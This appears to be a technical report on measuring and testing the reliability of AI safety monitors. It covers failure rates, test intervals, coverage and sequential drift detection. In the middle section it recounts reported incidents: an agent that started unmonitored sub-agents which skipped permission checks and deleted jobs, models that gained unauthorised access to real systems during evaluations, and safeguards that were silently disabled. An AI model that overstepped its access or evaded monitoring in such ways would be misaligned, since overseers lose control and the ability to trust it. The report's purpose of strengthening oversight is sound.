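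Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, applied such models to self-driving cars. California requires companies to report each disengagement, meaning each time the system or the safety driver decides that the driver must take over. The data cover four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They used miles driven as the exposure and compared growth models with a flexible curve that can follow bumps in the rate. They concluded that Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI had improved, while Zoox had stayed at about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Waymo's estimated rate roughly halved, from near 0.1 to about 0.05.

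### Overdispersion and the Waymo trend

A Poisson process assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely. Monthly counts then scatter around their expected values by a predictable amount, because the variance of each count equals its mean. The dispersion compares the actual scatter with this prediction:

dispersion = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected ÷ degrees of freedom,

where the degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. It should be close to 1. A value well above 1, called overdispersion, means that events cluster or that the fitted rate has the wrong shape.

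Pan, Hong and colleagues reanalysed the disengagements as monthly totals for each company, assuming that the rate changes by a fixed percentage each month.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

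The first two columns of figures show why exposure matters. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove 2.7 million miles.

Pan and colleagues corrected for overdispersion by multiplying each standard error by the square root of the dispersion. For Waymo, the estimated slope on a logarithmic scale is −0.021 a month, and the correction raises its standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. The slope is therefore only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Without the correction it would be 1.9 below, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. Over two years, the best estimate is a 40% fall in the rate, but the corrected 95% interval runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring Waymo's cars than to report progress.

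Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement after the correction. But Pony AI's improvement is less convincing than it looks, because Hong and colleagues found that two cars with very low mileage produced all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days.

The two analyses measure different kinds of variation in the Waymo data, so their results can both be right. Hong and colleagues tested whether some cars were persistently more prone to disengage than others and found almost no sign of it (p = 0.97). The dispersion measures scatter between months. A poor software release or a difficult new route could affect the whole fleet for a few weeks, producing this scatter without lasting differences between cars. The flexible curve also fitted Waymo's data much better than any smooth growth model did, which supports this explanation. Pan and colleagues mention clustered months, a changing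 fleet and changing routes as possible causes, and note that their correction widens the uncertainty without explaining the scatter.

Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a driver who fails to notice a hazard doesn't take over. Counts of missed attacks have the same defect, since they include only the misses that somebody found.

### Checking for constancy and independence

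A plot of the cumulative hazard is the simplest check on a set of lifetimes. At each failure, the developer divides 1 by the number of monitors that were still working just before it and adds the result to a running total. With ten monitors, the total is 0.10 after the first failure, 0.21 after the second and 0.34 after the third. If the hazard is constant, a plot of this total against age is roughly a straight line. An upward bend means the hazard is rising, and a flattening curve means the hazard is falling or the population is mixed. If both axes are logarithmic, a Weibull model gives a straight line with slope k.

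The developer should also make the same plot against the calendar date. An update can break monitors of different ages at once, so the failures may be spread evenly along the age axis but form a steep jump on the date of the update.

Counting failures is also an easy way to test whether they cluster after updates. Suppose a developer updates the model every four weeks and has recorded 12 failures. If updates had no effect, about three of those failures would fall in the weeks right after updates. Eight or more would fall there by chance only 0.3% of the time.

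For recurrent events, the developer can calculate the dispersion, which is the variance of the counts divided by their average. Suppose the chat service's investigators confirm 7, 15, 9, 22, 6 and 13 missed demands over six months. The average is 12 and the variance is 36, so the dispersion is 3.0. Independent misses at a constant rate would give a value this high about 1% of the time. Under the Poisson assumption, the 95% interval for the monthly average is 9.2 to 14.8. Widening it by a factor of √3 to account for the dispersion gives 7.2 to 16.8.

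Whether misses are independent matters when the developer wants to know if a repair worked. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each retraining or policy change as a repair and comparing failure rates before and after. Suppose the service has 72 misses in the six months before retraining and 48 in the six months after, with the same number of demands. A change at least this large in either direction would occur by chance 3% of the time if misses were independent, but 21% of the time with a dispersion of 3. In the second case, the developer doesn't yet have good evidence that retraining helped.

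None of these checks can prove that a rate is constant. With five or six failures, almost any pattern will pass.

### When a constant rate is good enough

The shortage of data is the best argument for assuming a constant failure rate. Five failures in 120 months of service give an estimated mean lifetime of 24 months, with a 95% interval from 10 to 74 months. That interval is already wide with one parameter, and adding a second would widen it. In simulations by Hong and colleagues, a simple growth model that was slightly wrong still gave smaller errors than the flexible curve in small samples, but it lost this advantage as the samples grew. More data hardly reduced the simple model's errors when it was badly wrong.

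A constant rate is also plausible when failures have many unrelated causes, as in complex hardware. Reliabilityweb's *What is exponential distribution?* recommends it as a first approximation for systems with several failure modes. Language model servers also fail in varied ways. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference software and operations. The argument holds only if no single cause dominates and the causes act independently. Configuration errors and operational mistakes are likely to cluster around releases, so the argument works better for infrastructure and inference software failures.

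The choice of model matters little over short periods if the developer knows the current hazard and no update is due. For example, a monitor with k = 2 and a mean lifetime of 24 months that has survived for a year now has a hazard of 3.3% a month. A developer who treats that rate as constant predicts a 3.2% chance of failure in the next month, while the true chance is 3.4%. Over the next year, the developer predicts a 32% chance, while the true chance is 45%.

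For the chat monitor, a constant rate of one total failure per 24 months is therefore reasonable for planning a month or two ahead, as long as the developer counts failures caused by updates separately. This rate is a poor basis for forecasting the miss rate, which has different causes and needs its own measurements.

Adopting a constant rate can also discourage people from collecting the data that would test it. The National Academies describe this happening with MIL-HDBK-217, a handbook of failure rates for electronics that became mandatory for reliability predictions. It gave single estimates from a line fitted to field data, and other sources of failure rates, such as independent experiments, gradually disappeared. A developer who starts with a constant rate should still record each monitor's age at failure, the date, the most recent update and the number of demands, because without these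 nobody can later check whether the rate was constant.

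## Setting the interval between scheduled tests

A developer can use the constant rate of one total failure per 24 months to decide how often to test the chat monitor for hidden failures. Recent disclosures show that such failures can last for most of a year.

### Safeguards that were off without anyone noticing

Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about the company's August 2026 risk report, describes how, from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges in that time.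 A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers had no record to check for anything odd.

Anthropic later had a language model search the transcripts for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the models. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the harm done, but it depends on how often the model missed harmful transcripts. The search was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. Anthropic concluded that other, similar faults were now more likely, and it revised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low.

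ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, picks out another case from the same document. An employee whose use of AI was outside both logging and monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and these were unmonitored too. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

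The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a third case, in which filters meant to remove certain transcripts from the training data did nothing for several generations of models because of a configuration error. Anthropic discovered this while investigating the behaviour of a recent model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fourth case, in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations because somebody had left the internet connection open in another organisation's test environment. Anthropic started looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed one of its own.

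In the last three cases, people learned of the failure through damage, strange behaviour or another company's bad news, not through a routine test. We can't calculate a failure rate from the cases because nobody has published how many safeguards worked throughout. All the cases come from one company, probably because it disclosed more. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

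### Sending known attacks through the live path

If an engineer had tested Anthropic's biological classifiers on their own in 2025, they would presumably have passed, because the fault was in the setting that bypassed them. To find such a fault, the tester has to send known attacks by the same path as a user's messages and follow them to the end:

1. List every route by which a message can reach the model, using network or billing records. The monitor's own configuration is a poor source, because it omits any route that nobody connected.
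2. On each route, send a few attacks that the monitor flagged at launch, from an account with ordinary settings.
3. Check that the service blocked the answer, that the flag appears in the log, and that an alert reached the right person in time.
4. Send some harmless messages as well, since a broken monitor that flags everything would otherwise pass.

Five attacks per route are enough to detect a total failure. If misses are independent, a working chat monitor with a 2% miss rate will miss all five about three times in a billion. A failed monitor that flags 0.1% of messages at random will catch at least one of the five only 0.5% of the time. The launch test needed 149 attacks because it had to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from slightly higher ones, while this test only has to distinguish 2% from nearly 100%. With so few attacks, this test won't reveal a rise from 2% to 6%.

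Testing a monitor that reads only a sample of the traffic takes many more messages. According to a table that ai.rud.is reproduces from Anthropic's report, monitors read all traffic on some internal routes and 25%, 5%, 0.2% or 0.02% on others. On a route sampled at 0.2%, a tester would have to send about 1,500 attacks for a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one, compared with 11 on a route sampled at 25%. The tester could mark the messages so that the monitor always reads them, but this would leave the sampling software untested.

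The test should also include the people who respond to flags. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the faults stayed in place longer. A test that ends when the software raises a flag would count those dismissed warnings as successes.

Developers can also use the live path to check claims about past incidents. Anthropic gave assurances that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in its three evaluation incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar objected that nobody outside the company can evaluate this claim while Anthropic withholds the logs. Replaying the recorded actions with the production safeguards on would test the claim more directly than debating it, although it couldn't show what the models would have tried next.

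### Average unavailability

Let τ be the time between tests, and suppose that the monitor works at the start of an interval. With a constant hazard λ, the probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − exp(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises in a nearly straight line from 0 just after one test to λτ just before the next, so its average over the interval is

unavailability ≈ λτ/2.

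If a monitor has failure rate λ and is tested at intervals of τ, it fails during an interval with probability of about λτ, and the failure then stays hidden for half the interval on average. The monitor is therefore in an undetected failed state for about λτ/2 of the time. Process engineers use this formula for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which can stick without anyone noticing until they are needed. The approximation is too high for long intervals, and the exact average is 1 − (1 − exp(−λτ))/(λτ).

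While the chat monitor is down, the service misses demands at a rate of 600 a month instead of 12, so each percentage point of unavailability adds 5.88 missed demands a month. The table uses the exact formula with λ = 1/24.

| Time between tests | Unavailability | Extra missed demands a month |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.07% | 0.4 |
| One week | 0.5% | 3 |
| One month | 2.1% | 12 |
| Three months | 6.0% | 35 |
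| One year | 21% | 125 |

With monthly tests, hidden failures therefore double the average number of missed demands, from 12 a month to 24. In about 96 months out of 100, the monitor works throughout and hidden failures add nothing. In the other four, it fails and misses about 300 extra demands before the next test. A developer who looks only at the average may be badly surprised, because the chance of at least one such month in a year is 39%.

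The formula assumes that the monitor works when the interval starts. Anthropic's classifiers never ran on the feedback platforms, so no hazard rate would have predicted that failure. Testing every route on launch day would have caught it, and a monthly test that included the feedback platforms would have caught it within a month. If traffic was even, that would have been after about 12 million exchanges instead of 133 million.

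It also assumes that repairs are instant. If the developer takes three days to repair the chat monitor and keeps the service running meanwhile, this adds λ × 0.1 month, or 0.4%, of unavailability. That is much less than the 2.1% with monthly tests but nearly as much as the total with weekly tests, so a developer who tests every week should also prepare for fast repairs.

A less obvious assumption is that demands arrive at the same rate whether or not the monitor works. Attackers who notice that nothing gets blocked will probably send more. If demands triple during a failure, a monitor tested monthly misses about 37 extra demands a month instead of 12.

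Process engineers apply the formula mainly to equipment that is rarely needed. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, treats a protective function as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year. A test then has a good chance of finding a failure before the first demand arrives. The chat monitor gets a demand every 72 minutes on average, so monthly or even daily tests will nearly always come after the first miss, though they limit how many demands get through. If one missed demand could be catastrophic, no practical test interval is short enough, and the developer needs another safeguard, such as a service that holds back every answer until the monitor has returned a score.

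### Failures that the test can't reveal

A routine test rarely reveals every kind of failure. It might use only English text, or skip a route that one large customer uses. Suppose the monthly test of the chat monitor has a coverage of 80%, and a full revalidation once a year finds everything else. Failures that the test can reveal then stay hidden for half a month on average, and the others for half a year. If C is the test coverage and T is the time between revalidations,

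unavailability ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2 = 1.7% + 5.0% = 6.7%.

The monthly test misses only a fifth of the failures, but these account for three-quarters of the unavailability. The table compares ways to reduce this unavailability.

| Plan | Failures the test can reveal | Failures it can't | Total | Extra missed demands a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly test, 80% coverage, yearly revalidation | 1.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 39 |
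| Weekly test instead | 0.4% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 32 |
| 90% coverage instead | 1.9% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 26 |
| Revalidation every six months instead | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.2% | 25 |

Testing four times as often helps less than adding a few new kinds of test case. Without any full revalidation, the second term would keep growing. After three years, there would be a 26% chance that the monitor had failed in a way the monthly test can't detect, even if it had passed all 36 tests.

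Developers can estimate coverage by deliberately breaking a copy of the monitor. They might disconnect a route, feed the monitor empty text, swap the labels or fill the log, and then count how many of these faults the routine test reveals. If it reveals 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. The total unavailability could then be between 3.5% and 12%. Even this range is probably optimistic, because engineers can only plant faults they have thought of, and they are likely to have designed the test with the same faults in mind.

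The leaks of written reasoning into Anthropic's training process are an example of faults that nobody had thought of. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning out of the calculation of rewards, because rewarding it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company admitted that it had at times believed nearly all the sources of leakage were gone, and then found more. It estimated that the leaks affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2% for an earlier model. Each round of checks had good coverage of the leaks that engineers already knew about.

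A full revalidation therefore needs people who didn't write the routine test. One way is to hire an attacker. ai.rud.is mentions that a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring early in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Another is to pause changes and review everything. In April 2026, Anthropic froze its production training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them, from broken tasks to configuration errors. Automated reviews were already running but could no longer keep up with the number of new environments.

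A revalidation can miss the same failures as the monthly test if the list of things to test is incomplete, because even a careful test has zero coverage of a platform that isn't on the list. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not treat the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, although the classifiers there had been off for nine months by then.

Testing can also cause failures. An engineer might switch off blocking to run the test and forget to switch it on again. If this happens in 1% of tests and lasts until the next one, the monitor is down for 1% of the time, which means six extra missed demands a month. This figure is the same for any interval, because more frequent tests create more of these failures but end each one sooner. With weekly tests, unavailability would therefore be 1.5% instead of 0.5%. The easiest remedy is to send one more known attack after restoring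 the normal settings.

### The cheapest interval

Frequent tests cost money, and rare ones leave failures hidden for longer. Let c be the cost of one test and d the cost of a month of undetected failure. The average cost per month is then

c/τ + dλτ/2.

The first term falls as τ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/τ² + dλ/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

τ* = √(2c/(λd)).

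If a test of the chat monitor costs $2,000 and a month of undetected failure costs $200,000, then τ* = √0.48 = 0.69 months, or about 21 days. The total cost is then about $5,800 a month, half for tests and half for failures. With monthly tests the total would be about $6,200 a month, and with quarterly tests about $13,200.

The cost changes slowly near the minimum, so a rough estimate of τ* is usually good enough. An interval half or twice as long as τ* raises the cost by only 25%. This helps because few developers will know λ well. In the earlier example of five failures, the mean lifetime could be anywhere from 10 to 74 months. The best interval would be 13 days for the shortest lifetime and 37 days for the longest, but testing every 21 days would keep the cost within 16% of the minimum across that range.

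The value of d is much harder to defend. A figure of $200,000 a month works out to $340 for each extra missed demand, which might be reasonable for spam or minor fraud but could be wrong by several orders of magnitude for help with a serious attack. If d is $20 million, the best interval falls to two days. A developer who can't put a price on a missed demand can instead set a limit on extra missed demands and calculate the interval from that. For example, keeping them below three a month requires testing the chat monitor about once a week.

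Reducing c is often the best investment. If the developer automates the test so that each run costs $20, the best interval is again about two days, and the total cost falls from $5,800 a month to about $580, not counting the cost of building the automation.

The same formula works for the yearly revalidation if λ includes only the failures that the routine test can't detect. With 80% coverage, these occur at 0.2/24 a month. If a revalidation costs $50,000, the best interval is √60 months, or nearly eight. A yearly schedule is a little too infrequent in this example, but it costs only about 10% more than the best one.

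### When the hazard rises with age

Passing a test shows that a monitor works that day, but it doesn't return the monitor to as-new condition. This makes no difference if the hazard is constant, but if the hazard rises with age, the monitor's unavailability increases each year even though it is still tested monthly.

An example Weibull model with k = 2 and a time scale η of 24 months has a mean lifetime of 21 months. Under this model, a monitor that works at the start of the month has the following average unavailability.

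| Month of service | Chance of failing during the month | Unavailability with monthly tests | Extra missed demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| 13th | 4.2% | 2.1% | 12 |
| 25th | 8.2% | 4.1% | 24 |

The unavailability averages 0.23% over the first three months and about 3% over the second year, so a developer who applied the early figure to the second year would underestimate the unavailability by a factor of about 13. Twelve passed tests in a row would not correct the mistake, since a monitor of this kind has a 78% chance of working throughout its first year.

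The best interval also gets shorter with age. If the hazard changes little between two tests, the developer can put its current value into the formula for τ*. In this example the hazard is t/288 a month at an age of t months, so the best interval is 42 days after three months, 21 days after a year and 15 days after two years. With a fixed interval of 21 days, the developer would test twice as often as necessary at three months and not quite often enough after the first year.

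Replacing or fully rebuilding the monitor resets its age if the hazard comes from something inside it, such as a server that slowly runs out of memory. If the hazard rises because attackers learn from failed attempts, a rebuild doesn't lower it, so the developer should keep the shorter interval.

### Calendar tests and tests triggered by events

The formulas so far assume that the probability of failure is constant or changes slowly, but total failures tend to cluster around releases. Suppose the developer of the chat service releases one update a month, releases cause 70% of total failures, and the other 30% occur at random times. A monthly test then gives very different results depending on its date.

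| Date of the monthly test | Failures from releases | Other failures | Total unavailability | Extra missed demands a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after each release | almost 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4 |
| Halfway between releases | 1.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 12 |
| Just before each release | 2.9% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 21 |

The number of tests is the same in every row, so moving the test from just before the release to just after it prevents 17 missed demands a month without adding any tests. Teams can easily get this wrong, because it seems natural to check everything before a release and then move on.

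Testing after every change is harder to justify when changes are frequent. With one release a month, each release has a 2.9% chance of breaking the monitor. Testing straight away instead of half a month later saves 0.029 × $100,000, or about $2,900, which is more than the $2,000 the test costs. With 300 small changes a month and the same overall failure rate, each test saves only about $10. The developer then has to use an automated test that costs less than that, or reserve the full test for changes that affect the monitor, its inputs or its log.

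Tests triggered by events also suit a safeguard that people use only occasionally. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. With only a monthly check, an environment might run thousands of times in the days after somebody opened a connection by mistake. Anthropic also required engineers to have each repaired training environment recertified before its next use, which makes sense because a repair is also a change to the environment.

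Calendar tests are the better choice for failures that no recorded change precedes. The unmonitored agents on Anthropic's cluster followed legacy instructions, so testing after each new change might never have led anyone to check them. Suppliers can alter their software without telling the developer, and a certificate can expire when nobody has changed anything. A developer who tests only after releases would also stop testing during a release freeze, when failures with other causes have the most time to accumulate. If the chat service went three months without a release or a test, these other failures alone would make the monitor unavailable about 1.9% of the time.

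A calendar also makes a missed test obvious, whereas a test that a change should have triggered can be skipped without leaving a gap in any schedule. But people may rush to meet the date. Anthropic (2026) says in the published history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it once finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid hurried, lower-quality work. For a monitor with a yearly revalidation, the coverage formula implies that doubling the interval from three months to six reduces unavailability only if the slower test covers more than one and a half times as many of the possible failures, for instance over 90% instead of 60%.

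Most developers will need to test both after each release and on a schedule, and their failure records can help them divide the effort. If eight of the last ten failures began within a day of a release, the test after each release should be the thorough one, and a cheap automated test can run every night. If the failures are scattered over time, most of the money should go to the scheduled test. Incidents at other companies are also good reasons to run a test. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own, and The Next Web notes that Anthropic publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. For example, a developer who reads about a setting that switches off both a classifier and its log can look for a similar setting in its own system that day.

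## Detecting decline between tests and deciding when to retrain

Five known attacks on each route are enough to detect that the chat monitor has stopped working, but too few to detect that its miss rate has risen from 2% to 5%. At 5%, the monitor would miss 30 demands a month instead of 12. The developer needs many demands with known outcomes to detect that rise, and ordinary traffic supplies very few.

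### The shortage of confirmed demands

Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ the new one, the number of demands needed is roughly

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a rise from 2% to 5%, n is about 190. For a rise from 2% to 3%, it is about 1,400. An exact calculation gives somewhat larger figures, because misses come in whole numbers.

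The chat service receives 190 demands in under ten days, but they are scattered among nearly ten million messages. A random audit of 1,000 messages a day would contain one demand every 50 days on average, so collecting 190 would take 26 years.

Practitioners report the same shortage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said they lacked good sets of correctly labelled cases, baselines, and rules for how large a deviation should trigger action. They also asked how to tell when a model has become stale and how often to monitor. The report is weak evidence of how common these gaps are today, because the workshops took place in spring 2025 and it collects opinions without counting how many developers have each problem. Better tools could close some of the gaps, but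 labelled demands are scarce mainly because attacks are rare.

### Three substitutes for a random audit

The quickest substitute is to plant demands by sending known attacks through the live path. At ten a day, the developer can send 190 in 19 days. The attacks should all be different, because an unchanged classifier gives the same text the same score. Planted attacks can reveal a change in the monitor, its threshold, the software around it or the model it reads. They can reveal a change in real attackers' methods only if somebody keeps writing new attacks that resemble the real ones.

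Reviewers could instead audit the unflagged messages that scored highest for suspicion. On the bell-curve model, the top-scoring 1% of all messages includes about 9,000 unflagged ones a day, which contain 88% of the missed demands. Reviewing 1,000 of these a day would find a missed demand every 26 days, compared with one every seven years in a random audit. The rise to 5% would take about four months to detect if the number of attacks stayed the same.

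Such an audit excludes attacks with low scores. The developer can correct for this by assigning, say, 100 of the 1,000 daily reviews to the rest of the traffic and weighting each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. A miss among the suspicious messages then counts as ten, and a miss elsewhere counts as about 9,900. This estimate is unbiased but very unstable. A single miss found in the rest of the traffic would add about 9,900 missed demands to the estimate for a month in which the service receives only 600.

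A second detector can also find misses. Reviewers check what it flags, and the share of confirmed demands that the first monitor missed estimates that monitor's miss rate. The estimate is right only if the two detectors miss different things.

We can compare these methods using the earlier example, in which a new attack makes up 5% of demands and gets past the monitor 90% of the time. The second detector misses 20% of ordinary demands and, like the monitor, 90% of those that use the new attack.

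| Method | Estimated miss rate at launch | Estimate after the new attack appears |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks from the launch test | 2% | 2% |
| Audit of the most suspicious unflagged messages only | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Second detector | 2% | 2.6% |
| True value | 2% | 6.4% |

All three methods would miss most of the rise, because the new attack works by looking harmless to detectors.

### User reports, and a decline that evaluations missed

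User reports cost little and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which user reports worked better than the company's evaluations. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. Users complained, but at first their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. Two more faults appeared at about that time. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers made the first fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

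Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

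These faults affected the quality of answers, not a safety monitor, but a monitor's failure would be just as hard to see if it affected only a small share of traffic. If the chat monitor missed everything on 0.8% of the traffic, its overall miss rate would rise only from 2% to 2.8%, and detecting that rise would take about 2,200 demands. If 16% of the traffic were affected, it would take fewer than 20. Tracking results for each server would reveal the fault sooner than tracking the overall rate. Anthropic's routing also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so a tester with a single account might have seen the fault every time or never. Planted attacks should therefore come from many accounts.

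Bias is a bigger problem than noise in user reports about a safety monitor. People whose harmless requests are blocked have a reason to complain, but people who get help with an attack don't. A monitor that stops working may therefore receive fewer complaints. Reports from victims or outside researchers can reveal harmful requests that the monitor missed, but they arrive late and mostly concern attacks that caused visible harm.

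### Watching traffic without labels

Because labels are scarce, developers often watch for changes in the inputs or in the monitor's scores. This works well for some faults, such as one that makes every score suddenly fall to zero.

But a change in traffic needn't be harmful. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from patients' ages. If the hospital starts to treat more young adults, the inputs change but the predictions may remain good, because the training data included many young adults and their risk is low. If it starts to treat much older patients, the predictions may fail. They may also fail without any change in patients' ages, for instance if a new strain of microbe is especially severe in children.

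People are also bad at guessing which changes matter to a model's performance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) altered images of handwritten digits and tested a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digit within the image hurt the network's performance most, even though it looked like the least harmful alteration to a human eye.

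The chat monitor has the further problem that demands make up only 0.002% of its traffic, so every attacker could change method on the same day without visibly altering the overall distribution of messages. If the miss rate rose from 2% to 5%, the monitor would raise 0.6 fewer flags a day, while random variation alone moves the daily total of about 1,020 by 32 either way. Detecting the drop from that total would take 48 years, even if harmless traffic never changed.

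A more promising approach is to estimate the errors themselves. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first one goes wrong. They use labelled data to choose a threshold that separates probable large errors from the rest. During deployment, they track the share of cases above this threshold and raise an alarm when it has clearly increased. The second model only needs to rank most large errors above small ones, so its estimates of their size can be inaccurate.

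In tests on artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On natural shifts between states and years in US census data, it detected 48% of the harmful ones, and 2% of its alarms were false. The artificial shifts were probably easier to detect because the researchers had removed certain groups from the training data and later brought them back, which concentrated the errors in recognisable groups.

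The guarantee against false alarms also depends on the assumption that cases which wrongly look like errors don't become more common in deployment. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this won't always hold exactly, though they found only small violations. Even if it holds, the method isn't guaranteed to detect harm. If the monitor confidently rates a new attack as harmless, the error model will probably miss it too, because that model was trained on older mistakes.

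*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes a method that detects change without labels. It assumes that only the proportions of the classes change, not what each class looks like. Such a method could suit a service that suddenly attracts more of the same attacks. The assumption fails if an attacker invents a disguise, because attacks then look different.

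### A betting test, step by step

Even with labels, repeated checks cause false alarms. If a developer runs a separate test each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated rechecking an ordinary confidence bound as each new result arrived. The bound was supposed to be wrong 10% of the time, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

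A sequential test allows the developer to look after every result. One kind works like a bet against the claim that the miss rate is still 2%. To detect a rise to 5%, the rules are:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Each time the monitor catches a demand, multiply the stake by 0.95/0.98, or 0.969.
3. Each time it misses one, multiply the stake by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

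If the miss rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 0.969 + 0.02 × 2.5 = 1, so the bet is fair and the stake is what mathematicians call a martingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that a series of fair bets ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the series lasts. The developer can therefore check the stake every day for years and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

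If the monitor catches the first 30 planted attacks, the stake falls to 0.39. A miss then raises it to 0.98, ten more catches lower it to 0.72, and another miss raises it to 1.8. The stake can reach 20 only if misses come faster than expected.

| Demands checked | Misses expected at 2% | Misses needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 7 |
| 200 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 10 | 20 |

If the miss rate is 5% from the start, the alarm comes after about 200 demands on average. If the decline begins later, the bet takes much longer to detect it, because the stake shrinks while the monitor is working well. After 600 demands at a 2% miss rate, the stake is typically below 0.001, and a rise to 5% would then take about 650 more demands to detect.

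A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart solves this by never letting the stake fall below 1, which is equivalent to starting a new bet at every demand and watching the most successful one. The developer loses the guarantee that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, since with endless new bets one will eventually succeed by luck. But Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result which implies that the average number of demands before a false alarm is at least the alarm threshold.

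With ten planted attacks a day, a threshold of 3,650 therefore guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms. The chart would detect a rise in the miss rate to 5% after about 47 days. The guarantee is very cautious, though. If the results are independent and the miss rate is exactly 2%, a threshold of about 35 is enough to average one false alarm a year. With that threshold, the chart would detect a rise to 5% after about 18 days and a rise to 10% in less than a week. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of a different test also shrinks as the shift becomes more harmful.

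The bet's guarantee holds only if the chance of a miss on each demand, given all earlier results, is at most 2%. Paraphrases break this condition because a miss on one makes a miss on the next more likely. Salako and Zhao's doubts about independence in launch tests also apply here, except that clustered misses cause false alarms rather than false confidence.

### Allowing for uncertainty about the starting rate

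The bet also assumes that the error rate at launch is known to be 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at launch, then update a lower bound on the average error rate since launch after each new label or batch of labels. Their test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the cases are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even if the data drift gradually.

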